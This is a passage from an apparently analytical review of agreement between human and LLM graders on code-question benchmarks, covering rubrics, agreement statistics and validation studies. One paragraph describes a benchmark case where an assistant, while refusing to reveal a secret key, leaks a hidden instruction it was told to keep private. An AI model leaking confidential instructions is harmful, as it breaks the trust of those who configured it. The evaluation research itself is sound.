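| Score | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 6 | Correct, general and clear |
| 5 | Has the key ideas but uses English or technical terms badly |
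| 4 | Has the key ideas, but a reader could misinterpret it |
| 3 | Too vague to call right or wrong |
| 2 | Mostly right, with at least one clear mistake |
| 1 | Shows some understanding but has several mistakes or only describes details |
| 0 | Shows almost no understanding |

An explanation that fitted several levels got the lowest of them. "Place of smallest" therefore got 3 and the explanation about printing got 2.

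Two people graded each explanation independently. The median alpha over the 52 questions was 0.775, and alpha was above 0.8 for 22 questions but below 0.667 for 15. Alpha was negative for one question, where the code printed each number in a list on its own line. One grader gave 3 to explanations that didn't mention the separate lines, and the other gave similar explanations 6. A question-specific rubric could have stated in one sentence whether that detail mattered, which the general scale couldn't do.

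To check the scores, Chen and colleagues also asked fifteen instructors who had never seen the scale to rank sets of four explanations from best to worst. The instructors agreed with the scores on which of two explanations was better 65% of the time when the scores differed by one point, and about 80% of the time when they differed by two. A one-point difference between two answers is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is better.

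### Student programs and repeated grading

Agreement was much lower when Messer and colleagues asked 28 students to grade beginners' Java programs, a related task that involves marking code rather than prose. The graders were final-year undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students, and 21 had never graded before. They were split into seven groups of four, and everyone in a group graded the same 40 programs, giving letter grades from F to A++ in four categories. The programs simulated predators and prey, and the students who wrote them had a lot of freedom in what to build.

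The second batch of 20 programs secretly included one from the first, to test how consistently each grader graded. The last row of the table shows the average difference between the two grades for this program, counting A to A− as one step.

| | Correctness | Elegance | Readability | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
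| Change on regrading, in steps | 1.79 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.57 |

Gwet's AC2 also corrects for chance, but its correction is less affected when most items get similar scores. Only about 10% of the grades here were below B−, which helps explain why the two measures give such different values. The measures also rank the categories differently. Readability has one of the lowest alphas but the highest AC2, so the finding that people agree most on correctness depends on which measure is used.

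Graders sometimes gave the same program very different grades. One program got a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. It completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Two graders penalised this heavily, while the others gave more weight to the extra features. Another program got two Fs, an A and an A+. The researchers had accidentally added files that stopped it from running. They told graders to delete the files and try again, but some may not have done so.

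Graders disagreed most about middling programs, for which the rubric was vague. A program earned a D if "some" tasks were incomplete and a C if it worked for "the majority" of inputs. In the group that agreed most on correctness, all four graders gave the same grade to only two programs. Both got an F, one because it contained only the code supplied with the assignment and the other because it didn't run.

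Twenty-two graders failed to notice the repeated program, and only one of them gave it the same grades in all four categories. Yet 24 of the 28 graders said they had graded consistently. Grades for the repeated program changed least in elegance and readability, though agreement between graders, measured by alpha, was lower in both than in correctness. Perhaps each grader had stable personal tastes that the others didn't share. But each person regraded only one program, so the differences between categories could be due to chance.

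Graders' inconsistency with their own earlier scores limits how closely they can agree with each other. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations between each grader's first and second scores for the same answers, and the errors are random, the correlation between the two graders should be at most √(*r*₁*r*₂). For example, if each grader's repeated scores correlate at 0.7, the two graders' scores should correlate with each other at 0.7 at most.

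Messer and colleagues had planned to use the human grades as a "gold standard" for testing automatic graders, but they now doubt that such a standard exists. They also reject the argument that an automatic grader is good enough if its grades fall within the wide range of human grades, since that would make bad human grading the target.

### The categories people agree on least

For answers to questions about code, the best evidence on agreement in each category comes from the DeepRepoQA study, in which three experts scored answers using the five categories from SWE-QA. Peng and colleagues report an alpha of 0.84 for accuracy, 0.82 for completeness, 0.83 for relevance and 0.82 for coherence, but only 0.32 for clarity. The high agreement on coherence is encouraging, but it could also arise if all three experts lowered the coherence score whenever an answer's conclusion was wrong.

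Alpha for all categories together was 0.84, but agreement varied between pairs of experts. Two experts ranked the answers almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The third expert's correlations with them were only 0.68 and 0.67, which the researchers attributed to a personal rating style.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) shows that low agreement on style can be partly a statistical effect. The study looked at feedback on students' explanations of code, another neighbouring task. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 feedback messages, and OpenAI's model o1 wrote 90. Three of the researchers, who didn't know which were which, scored every message from 0 to 2 on five criteria. Then o1 scored them too. The table gives averages over the three pairs of researchers and over the three researcher-model pairs.

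| Criterion | Weighted kappa, people | Same score, people | Weighted kappa, person and model | Same score, person and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what is right | 0.55 | 75% | 0.34 | 58% |
| Identifies a mistake | 0.45 | 69% | 0.22 | 57% |
| Gives guidance | 0.56 | 81% | 0.34 | 64% |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 0.71 | 78% | 0.57 | 75% |
| Sounds conversational | 0.32 | 93% | 0.28 | 93% |

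Conversational tone has the lowest kappa but the highest percentage agreement, because nearly every message got full marks for it. The same might be true of clarity in the DeepRepoQA study, where clarity scores were high on average. Checking this would require knowing how many points apart the experts' scores were.

The disagreement about identifying a mistake is more serious, because graders gave different scores nearly a third of the time. The rubric gave 2 points for stating a mistake explicitly and 1 for only implying it, and most disagreements were by one point. For acknowledging what was right, two-point disagreements were more than twice as common as one-point disagreements, so graders usually disagreed about whether the feedback did this at all rather than how well.

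People agreed with the model much less than with each other on every criterion except tone. For the total score, average kappa was 0.56 between people and 0.34 between a person and the model, perhaps partly because the people had practised together and the model had only the written rubric. Some of the disagreement was systematic, since the model scored its own feedback higher than people did and the teaching assistants' feedback lower.

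The researchers started with four levels for each criterion but dropped to three because they couldn't reliably tell four apart. In 2020, largely the same group had gone from four levels to seven. The two decisions are compatible because the seven-level scale had to cover correctness, generality and ambiguity at once, while each three-level scale covers one quality.

Human graders sometimes agree about style as well as they do about content. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), human alpha on code summaries was 0.69 to 0.81 for content but only 0.56 to 0.62 for conciseness and fluency. But in *CRScore* (2024), two people who rated comments on code changes reached 0.89 for conciseness, slightly higher than their 0.85 for comprehensiveness. They had a detailed codebook and a corrected list of the points each comment could make. With such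 a list, a grader can judge conciseness by looking for unnecessary points instead of relying on taste.

### Separating severity from quality

When different people grade different answers, a low score may mean a bad answer or a severe grader. A many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, tries to separate the two. Shin, Li and colleagues, in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, applied it to 249 exchanges between C++ students and an AI tutor. Two trained experts judged whether each of the tutor's replies met five criteria. If *p* is the probability that grader *r* says reply *i* meets criterion *j*, the core of the model is

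ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θᵢ − *b*ⱼ − *s*ᵣ

Here θᵢ is the quality of the reply, *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of the criterion and *s*ᵣ is the severity of the grader. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a yes, which are 0 when a yes and a no are equally likely. If a reply has quality 1, the criterion has difficulty 0.5 and the grader has average severity, 0, the log-odds are 0.5 and the chance of a yes is 62%. If a grader of severity 1 scores the same reply, the log-odds are −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%.

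The computer estimates all the terms together, but the logic is easier to follow in steps. A grader is more severe than another if they say yes less often to the same replies on the same criteria. This comparison is possible only if some replies have more than one grader. A criterion is harder than another if graders say yes to it less often across the same replies. After the model adjusts for severity and difficulty, a reply that still gets more yeses than expected has higher quality.

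Shin and colleagues also included a term for whether the student had given the tutor enough information. Their results were:

| Criterion | Yes from first grader | Yes from second grader | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 53% | 51% | 1.52 |
| Locates the mistake | 54% | 48% | 1.55 |
| Gives relevant guidance | 41% | 39% | 0.00 |
| Guidance is accurate | 89% | 88% | −1.58 |
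| Next steps are correct | 83% | 87% | −1.49 |

The two graders' estimated severities were −0.036 and +0.036, a gap that changes the chance of a yes by less than 2 percentage points. This fits the percentages in the table, but the difficulty estimates don't. Both graders judged every reply on every criterion, so the criterion with the fewest yeses should have the highest difficulty estimate. Relevant guidance has the fewest yeses, but its estimate is far below those for identifying and locating the mistake. The term for missing information is too small to explain this, so the paper's conclusion that diagnosing mistakes is the tutor's main weakness is doubtful.

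Equally severe graders can still disagree by saying yes equally often but to different replies, and the researchers report that kappa was low to moderate. A single severity for each grader can also hide opposite tendencies. The first grader was 6 percentage points more lenient than the second about locating the mistake, but 4 points stricter about next steps. A model with a separate severity for each grader on each criterion could allow for this but, like the ICC, couldn't detect an error that all the graders share.

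### Training, discussion and expertise

Discussion can raise agreement a great deal. When Kabir and colleagues labelled errors and other faults in ChatGPT's answers, two of them first labelled 20 answers using a list of 24 labels. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that also allows for more than two graders, was 0.45. They then discussed every disagreement, merged overlapping labels and rewrote unclear definitions. When they relabelled ten of the same answers, kappa rose to 0.79. After another revision, they labelled 20 new answers with the remaining 19 labels and reached 0.83, which is a better test because they had already discussed the earlier ten.

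Agreement improved partly because the researchers had fewer distinctions to make. After the last check, the two researchers split up the remaining answers, so only one person labelled each answer. The kappa of 0.83 measures their agreement at the start of this work, and their standards could have diverged later. Shin and colleagues met halfway through their grading to guard against this.

A shared rubric also helps graders agree. In *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, which covers another neighbouring task, grading fixes to code, human graders had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.307, which improved significantly when they shared a high-quality rubric. But the graders of Java programs agreed poorly despite sharing a rubric, which they hadn't been trained to apply. RubberDuckBench's graders, who belonged to the team that wrote its detailed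 rubrics, agreed almost perfectly. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the difference in agreement is due to training.

The evidence that expertise improves agreement is weaker. Among the graders of Java programs, those with up to a year's experience agreed no better than those with none, and graders with higher degrees didn't reliably agree more. Graders with over a year's experience were more consistent with themselves, but there were only four of them. In the feedback study by Chen and colleagues, two of the three graders had taught on the course. Kappa for the total score was 0.58 between those two and 0.55 between each of them and the third grader. All three had practised together on three rounds of 20 messages, which may have mattered more than teaching experience.

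Higher agreement after training isn't always an improvement, because discussion can lead graders to share a misreading of the rubric. The instructors' rankings of the student explanations are useful here because the instructors had not taken part in the training.

### Graders who see the same AI feedback

Researchers have also tried using AI to help people apply a rubric. In a 2026 workshop study, people rated AI-written code in five programming languages for qualities such as readability, style and modularity. They gave over 2,400 ratings, some on their own and some with feedback from an AI that the researchers had adapted to the rubric. With the feedback, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, rose by up to 0.19. The researchers credit clearer guidelines and say that the graders kept their own judgement.

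Cronbach's alpha ignores differences in how harshly graders score, so the increase doesn't show that they gave the same scores more often. Two graders who read the same AI feedback may also agree only because both followed it.

Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's real quality, any error a grader picks up from the AI, and the grader's own random error. Call the variances of these *T*, *B* and *E*, and assume that the three are unrelated. The correlation between two graders is then

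(*T* + *B*) / (*T* + *B* + *E*)

and the correlation between one grader's scores and real quality is

√(*T* / (*T* + *B* + *E*))

The AI could raise agreement by reducing *E*, if it clarifies the rubric, or by adding *B*, if it misleads both graders in the same way:

| | *T* | *B* | *E* | Correlation between graders | Correlation with real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI feedback | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
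| AI clarifies the rubric | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| AI adds a shared error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Agreement between the graders rises by the same amount in both cases, but the scores become more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other. The workshop study also found that scores in different categories were more strongly correlated when graders had AI help, with a correlation of 0.85 between readability and understandability. The researchers see this as a sign of more coherent ratings, but it could also mean that graders took one overall impression from the AI and used it for both categories.

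Researchers could tell these explanations apart by putting deliberate mistakes in some of the AI feedback and seeing whether graders repeat them. They could also compare the assisted scores with those of experts who had not seen the feedback. Without such a check, AI-assisted scores are a poor standard for testing a model grader, because the human graders may have copied the errors that the test is supposed to detect.

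## Checks of model graders against people

Code-QA-Bench and RepoProbe report no comparison of their model graders' scores with people's, so readers can't tell how closely the scores match the ones people would give. Other benchmarks do report a comparison, but the human graders, the material they graded and the measure of agreement differ between benchmarks.

### The same ranking with different gaps

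For SWE-QA, Peng and colleagues recruited three professional software engineers from outside the research team, each with more than three years' experience. For each question, the engineers saw the reference answer and five answers from GPT-5.1. The model had written one without the project, two with extracts retrieved by a search, and two inside the tools SWE-agent and OpenHands. The answers were unlabelled and in random order, and the engineers scored them out of 20 in the same five categories as the model grader. These are the average totals:

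| How GPT-5.1 answered | Engineers | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| No repository | 66.43 | 61.41 |
| Extracts of single functions | 73.46 | 66.57 |
| Extracts of 500 lines | 73.62 | 66.79 |
| SWE-agent | 81.79 | 69.20 |
| OpenHands | 82.33 | 70.79 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the paper describes this as a high level of agreement. But it reports no agreement coefficient, either between the engineers and the model or among the engineers, and doesn't give the number of questions they graded. The correlation between the two columns is 0.97, but it is based on five pairs of averages, which can match well even if the graders often disagree about single answers.

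The sizes of the gaps match less well. According to the engineers, OpenHands improved GPT-5.1's answers by 15.9 points. According to the model grader, it improved them by only 9.4. The category scores show where the difference comes from:

| Gain from OpenHands | Engineers | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +5.13 | +2.64 |
| Completeness | +6.46 | +4.23 |
| Relevance | +0.76 | +0.59 |
| Clarity | +0.35 | −1.27 |
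| Coherence | +3.20 | +3.19 |

The gain in coherence from using OpenHands is almost the same in the engineers' scores as in the model grader's, which is surprising given how loosely the prompt defines coherence. The engineers scored coherence about 2.7 points higher than the model did, with or without OpenHands. For accuracy, the model scored answers written without the repository higher than the engineers did (9.62 against 8.75), but scored answers from OpenHands lower (12.26 against 13.88).

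The engineers also didn't see the loss of clarity that the model grader's scores showed when GPT-5.1 used tools. Their average clarity scores for the five methods were all between 18.12 and 18.50. They gave the lowest average to answers written without the repository, and the model grader gave those same answers its highest. The drop in clarity scores may therefore come from the grader rather than the answers, at least for GPT-5.1.

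The gaps are probably smaller partly because the model grader's prompt includes an instruction to keep high scores rare, which pushes the scores of good answers closer together. The engineers evidently didn't follow that rule, since their average scores for relevance and clarity were above 18. They also saw all five answers to a question together, which makes differences easier to notice, while the model grader saw one at a time.

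The check supports using the model grader to tell whether a tool makes a large difference. All the answers came from GPT-5.1, so the check doesn't show that the grader would rank different models as people would. It therefore can't confirm small differences between models, such as GPT-5.1's lead of 0.64 points over GLM-4.6 in OpenHands.

### Agreement on single answers

RubberDuckBench was much less favorable to model graders. Three of its authors independently marked every answer and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.991. When Mohammed and colleagues tried model grading, the correlation was 0.709, with errors of more than 20% in some cases, so they kept to human marking.

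The comparison is probably unfair to the model. Three authors wrote the rubrics and three marked the answers. These may not have been the same three, but all of them belonged to a team of five, so they could agree in advance on what a deduction meant. A model would have to work that out from the text. The 0.991 shows that insiders can apply these rubrics very consistently. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the model would require marks from programmers who had only the written rubrics.

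It is also hard to interpret the 0.709. The paper doesn't name the grading model or say how many answers it marked. It identifies the statistic as ICC3, a consistency ICC, but not whether the figure describes one grader or an average of several. If ICC₁ is the value for one grader, the value for the average of *k* graders is

ICCₖ = *k* × ICC₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC₁)

If 0.991 is the value for the average of three people's scores, the value for one person is still 0.97. But if 0.709 is the value for the average of a person's and a model's scores, the value for a single grader is only 0.55.

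*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, August 2026) provides a larger check, with graders from outside the team. It uses the SWE-QA questions to compare two ways for a model to find code. In semantic search, the model retrieves passages from an index built in advance. In deep agentic search, it sends a second model, called a sub-agent, to explore the files and report back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and passed 65.2% of those from semantic search and 46.2% of those from deep agentic search.

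Three software engineers then graded 800 of the answers, 100 from each combination of four models and two search methods, without knowing which was which. Each engineer gave a verdict of pass, partial or fail and an overall score out of 100. Fleiss' kappa among the engineers was 0.81. The researchers compared the majority verdict and the average score with the model grader's:

| Model grader compared with the engineers | All answers | Semantic search | Deep agentic search |
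|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 84% | 87% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Average difference in points | 5.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |

(With 400 answers for each method, the overall average difference should be about 5.4 rather than 5.2.)

This is the most informative of the checks on questions about code, because it covers many individual answers and reports how well the engineers agreed with each other. But the average difference of about 5 points probably combines many small differences with a few very large ones. The standard deviation of the scores was probably above 20 points, judging by the variation between the two methods' scores on the same questions. With that much variation, a correlation of 0.83 means that the root-mean-square difference, which gives extra weight to large errors, was at least 11 points. It could be that far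 above the average only if a few differences were very large.

The direction of the disagreements also matters when comparing two search methods. The model grader and the engineers disagreed on 13% of verdicts for semantic search and 19% for deep agentic search. If the model was too lenient in nearly all of the semantic search disagreements and too harsh in nearly all of the deep agentic search ones, its errors could have produced the entire 19-point gap between the methods. That would be very unlikely, and the paper contains no sign of it. The engineers' own pass rates for the two methods would show whether it happened, but the paper doesn't give them.

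The engineers gave one overall score rather than five, so the check also can't show whether the model grader measures accuracy, completeness or coherence correctly.

The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify what went wrong in the 1,621 answers that failed. Two of them classified 400 of these failures themselves. Kappa between the two was 0.86 for the fault in the answer and 0.78 for its cause. Kappa between their agreed labels and the model's was 0.82. This check covers only answers that the model had failed, so it can't reveal bad answers that the model had passed.

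### What counts as a pass

In this study, the model grader scores each of the five categories from 0 to 10. The total is

total = 2 × (accuracy + completeness + relevance + clarity + coherence)

An answer passes with 70 or more, is partial from 50 up to 70, and fails below 50. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues describe passing answers as correct, but accuracy makes up only a fifth of the total. The earlier false answer about `load_timeout` got 1 out of 5 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 5 for coherence, which become 2, 4 and 10 on this scale. With 10 each for relevance and clarity, the scores add up to 36, which is doubled to give a total of 72, so the answer passes despite giving the wrong result. A grader might lower the coherence score because the prompt asks for reasoning supported by the code, but the answer would still pass with 9 out of 10.

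The researchers attribute the thresholds to the benchmark, but the SWE-QA paper doesn't contain any. They also say they used its rubric unmodified, but their prompt replaces the 20-point scale and its detailed levels with a single question per category, and drops the instruction to be strict. Gemini 3 Flash with semantic search averaged 89.2 under this prompt, while no system in the SWE-QA paper scored above 70.79. The models also differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. So the engineers' agreement with the new prompt isn't evidence that SWE-QA's original prompt works.

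The pass mark strongly affects the size of the gap between the two search methods. For Gemini 3 Flash, their average scores differ by 30.9 points, but their pass rates differ by 49.6 percentage points at the pass mark of 70. When the researchers moved the pass mark from 50 to 90, the gap in pass rates varied between 27.8 and 63.1 percentage points. Semantic search stayed ahead for all four models at every pass mark tested.

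### Checks on yes/no items

Graders in SWE Atlas have a simpler task, which is to judge whether an answer satisfies one rubric item. Raghavendra and colleagues compared 200 human verdicts with verdicts from three models. Agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which they then chose as the benchmark's grader.

These are the highest figures for any of the benchmarks, but the sample is small. The 200 verdicts cover writing tests and reorganising code as well as questions about code, with no separate figure for the questions. Rubrics for the three tasks average about 15 items, so if people graded whole rubrics, the verdicts came from only about 13 answers. Treating the verdicts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.88 is roughly 0.81 to 0.95, a range that includes GPT-5's result. The paper doesn't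 report how many people graded or whether they agreed with each other.

A grader and a person can also agree on most items but disagree on whole answers, because one failed item fails the answer. If half the items are satisfied, a kappa of 0.88 means that they disagree on 6% of items. If the disagreements are independent, they will agree on all ten items in a rubric only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), though they may still both fail an answer because of different items. SWE Atlas has no human check of its verdicts on whole answers.

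Two studies of related tasks used larger samples. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models on software specifications, which describe what a program should do before anyone writes it. A model reads a proposed change to a project such as Linux and lists the proposal's flaws and how to fix them. The yes/no items used to grade its answer come from the objections and solutions in the project's own expert review. Three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade each item three times.

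Two people independently graded 852 items from 28 of the models' answers. They agreed on 89.6% of items (kappa 0.75). A single verdict from a model grader agreed with a person's verdict on 89.9% of items on average (kappa 0.74). The majority of all nine model verdicts agreed with one person on 92.4% of items and with the other on 89.7%.

When both people gave the same verdict, the models' majority verdict matched theirs 95.8% of the time and differed on about 32 items. The two people disagreed on another 89 items, where the majority verdict matched the first person's on about 56 and the second person's on about 33. The 95.8% is too high as an estimate for the whole benchmark because it excludes these disputed items, which tend to be the hardest.

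Peng, Qi and colleagues, a different team from SWE-QA's, tested 18 models as graders in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026). Their benchmark, RuVerBench, includes 843 yes/no items about records of AI systems carrying out programming tasks and 1,615 about research reports. The programming records list the system's messages, commands and results, and average 49,400 tokens (words or parts of words), so the evidence for one item may be scattered across a very long text.

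Hired annotators and an internal group labelled every item separately. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers then rechecked the disagreements to settle the final labels. To score the model graders, they used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of satisfied items passed + share of unsatisfied items failed)

On this measure, a grader that passes every item scores 50%, however many items are satisfied. The researchers calculated the score for each category of item and averaged the results. On the programming records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%. People scored 90.5%, but this is probably too high because their own labels helped to decide the final labels.

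Model graders do worse on some kinds of item than their overall scores suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on items about planning but 72.1% on items about tool use. In an example based on a real case, a user asks an AI assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant refuses, but quotes a hidden instruction that it was supposed to keep private. A model grader had to decide whether the assistant avoided quoting its instructions, and said yes because the assistant had refused to reveal the key. The grader judged whether the assistant behaved well overall instead of answering the question in the rubric. A grader could make the same mistake on an item about code by passing a generally good explanation that lacks the required fact.

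For RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues also found that checking several items in one request saved money but made the verdicts less accurate. Majority voting improved accuracy, but each extra vote helped less than the last.

### Why repeatable scores can be wrong

Repeating the grading can't reveal a mistake that a grader makes every time. Suppose a rubric item about `load_timeout` requires an answer to say that the string gives a different result from the number, and an answer says that the number gives 30 and the string gives 0. A person would pass the answer, but a grader that requires the word "different" would fail it every time, and five identical verdicts would look like strong evidence that the answer should fail.

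SWE Atlas's figures show that a grader can give nearly the same verdicts every time and still disagree with people. Over five runs on 30 answers, its grader gave identical verdicts on 99.2% of items, with an average kappa of 0.98 between runs. Its kappa with people was 0.88, which implies that it disagreed with them on about 6% of items if half the items were satisfied, or 4% if four-fifths were. Only 0.8% of items had verdicts that changed between runs, so most of these disagreements would recur in every run.

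Agreement between different models is better evidence, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Raghavendra and colleagues had three newer models judge 1,306 items. None of the three is the model that grades the benchmark. Kappa was 0.837 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 0.746 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.739 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Some simple mathematics helps to interpret these figures. Suppose half the items are satisfied, and two graders make independent mistakes that are equally common on satisfied and unsatisfied items. If their kappas with the correct verdicts are κ₁ and κ₂, their kappa with each other is

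κ₁₂ = κ₁ × κ₂

Two graders who each have a kappa of 0.88 with the correct verdicts would therefore have a kappa of 0.77 with each other. So graders whose kappa with each other is around 0.74 may still be fairly accurate. If it is well above the product of their kappas with the correct verdicts, that suggests they share some mistakes.

The older Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had kappas of 0.78 and 0.84 with people, so their kappa with each other should be about 0.66 if their mistakes are unrelated. Their successors had a kappa of 0.837 with each other. Either the newer models are much more accurate, with kappas of about 0.91 each with people, or they make some of the same mistakes. The two tests also used different samples. Having people grade the newer test's items would show which explanation is right.

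SLR-Eval has the most data on agreement between model graders, with nine verdicts on each of 39,698 items. All nine were the same for 85.8% of items, and two verdicts chosen at random agreed 94.1% of the time. The 94.1% includes agreement between runs of the same model, which make up nine of the 36 possible pairs. Even if those runs always agreed, different models must have agreed at least 92.1% of the time in the other 27 pairs. Hamblin and colleagues warn that separate runs can share a model's errors and that these figures don't establish accuracy. The majority verdict did contradict both people on about 32 items.

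### Whether yes/no items explain the higher agreement

The high kappa in SWE Atlas might suggest that yes/no items make model graders more reliable. The other checks make this less clear:

| Check | Type of decision | Agreement between people | Model grader's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubberDuckBench | Points deducted | ICC 0.991 | ICC 0.709, details not given |
| Agentic search | Pass, partial or fail | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.74 |
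| SWE Atlas | Yes/no items | Not reported | Kappa 0.88 |
| SLR-Eval | Yes/no items | Kappa 0.75 | Kappa 0.74 for a single verdict |
| RuVerBench, programming records | Yes/no items | 90.5% balanced accuracy, against the final labels | 89.4% for the best model |

If half the items are satisfied, a balanced accuracy of 89.4% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79. So kappa for yes/no items ranges from 0.74 to 0.88, and the agentic-search study reached 0.74 with a general rubric. Only SWE Atlas is far above 0.74, and it has the smallest sample.

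Part of the difference could come from the choice of statistic. The agentic-search study used ordinary kappa, which ignores the size of a disagreement. The grader and the engineers disagreed on 16% of verdicts. If those disagreements were all one level apart, and the shares of passes, partials and fails matched the full results, the same verdicts would give a quadratic-weighted kappa of about 0.90, which is higher than the figure for SWE Atlas. The true value is probably lower, since some disagreements may have been between a pass and a fail.

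Easy items could also raise agreement, and it's usually easy to see that an answer doesn't mention a point at all. No system satisfied 35.6% of the items in SLR-Eval, but these items can't explain much of the agreement between its model graders. Fleiss' kappa for the nine verdicts is 0.84, and even if the graders agreed perfectly on these items, it would still be 0.80 on the rest.

Removing bad items before grading may matter more. RuVerBench dropped about 6% of its original items because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. SWE Atlas also had experts remove faulty items. SLR-Eval changed or removed 24% of its draft items, and its instructions required writers to state in each item which near misses earn no credit. Much of the disagreement that would have appeared during grading therefore came up while the rubric was being written. This is an advantage of question-specific items,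 but it depends on careful editing as well as on the yes/no format. Removing ambiguous items can also make a rubric narrower if they concerned something important, such as whether an explanation is convincing.

The best test would have the same people and the same model grade the same answers once with yes/no items and once on a scale, and report the same statistic for both. None of these studies did that. RepoProbe's comparison of checklists with a general rubric comes closest, but it tested only self-consistency.

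## Whether model graders match a single human grader

Researchers often defend a model grader by saying it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim about grading commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in code. Six developers scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change ("What") and how well it explained the reason for it ("Why"). The Spearman correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average of the six developers' scores was 0.65 for What and 0.78 for Why. The correlations between pairs of developers were about as high, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4 can reach "human-level proficiency".

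This comparison favours GPT-4 because it measures the model against the average of six people but each person against only one other. A pooled label, such as this average, is the mean, median or majority of several human scores, treated as the right score. Pooling cancels out much of the random error in individual scores, so a pooled label is easier to agree with than one person's score.

### Agreement with one person and with an average

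Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and the grader's own random error, and that both have a variance of 1. Two people's scores then correlate at 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. In the average of *k* people's scores, the variance of the error falls to 1/*k*. A separate grader whose error has variance *v* correlates with that average at

*r* = 1 / √[(1 + *v*)(1 + 1/*k*)]

Suppose each person's grading errors have the same variance as the true scores (*v* = 1), and the model is compared with the average of six people (*k* = 6). A model exactly as noisy as one person then correlates with that average at *r* = 0.65, while two people correlate with each other at 0.50, so the model looks better than a person. A much worse model, with 2.4 times a person's error variance, still correlates with the average at 0.50 and looks as good as a person.

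| People in the average | Grader as noisy as a person | Grader with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

A fair test compares one person with the average of the other five. In this example the result is again 0.65, so the model does as well as the person.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on the claim about commit messages. For What, which measures whether a message describes the change, scores from pairs of developers correlated at 0.67 on average. If their errors were independent, one developer would correlate with the average of the other five at about 0.78, well above GPT-4's 0.65. For Why, which measures whether a message explains the change, pairs correlated at roughly 0.7. Under the same assumption, one developer would correlate with the average of the rest at about 0.80, close to GPT-4's 0.78. GPT-4 may therefore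 be nearly as good as one developer at judging Why, but not What.

### How the re-analysis works

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) calculated this fairer baseline from the original human scores in three datasets. For each dataset, they used the model grader whose scores the original study had found closest to the human scores, but for the readability dataset they considered only models available through an online service.

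| Dataset | Items | People per item | Categories | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | Content adequacy, conciseness, fluency | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | What, Why | GPT-4 |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | Readability | Mistral Large |

The code summaries are the closest of the three to answers about code, since each explains in prose what a function does. They come from *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, by Crupi and colleagues. For each of 198 long Java and Python functions, the researchers collected the original programmer's summary and summaries by five models. Nine people with master's degrees in computing shared the scoring. The researchers first considered using an existing set of more than 6,000 ratings, but rejected it because its raters agreed poorly on content adequacy (alpha was about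 0.2). Their own raters had clear guidelines and agreed much better, which makes them a demanding standard for a model.

The readability scores are for code rather than prose. Nine computer science students had rated 124 Java methods from 1 to 5, and *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings like these with scores from ten models.

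The re-analysis has four steps, all using the version of Krippendorff's alpha for ranked scores:

1. **Group the items by how well people agree.** For summaries, consensus is high if all three people gave the same score, partial if two did and low if all three differed. For commit messages, it is high if all six scores were the same, partial if they spanned one point and low if they spanned two or more. For readability, the groups depend on how many of the nine students gave the median score.
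2. **Calculate a matched human baseline.** Hold out each person in turn and compare that person's scores with the median of the others' scores. Then compare the model's scores with the median of everyone's.
3. **Treat the model as an extra grader.** Compare it with one person at a time, and compare people with each other in the same way. This step uses no pooled label.
4. **Check the effect of selecting disputed items.** Repeat the comparison with different people choosing the items and scoring them, or with a person in the model's place.

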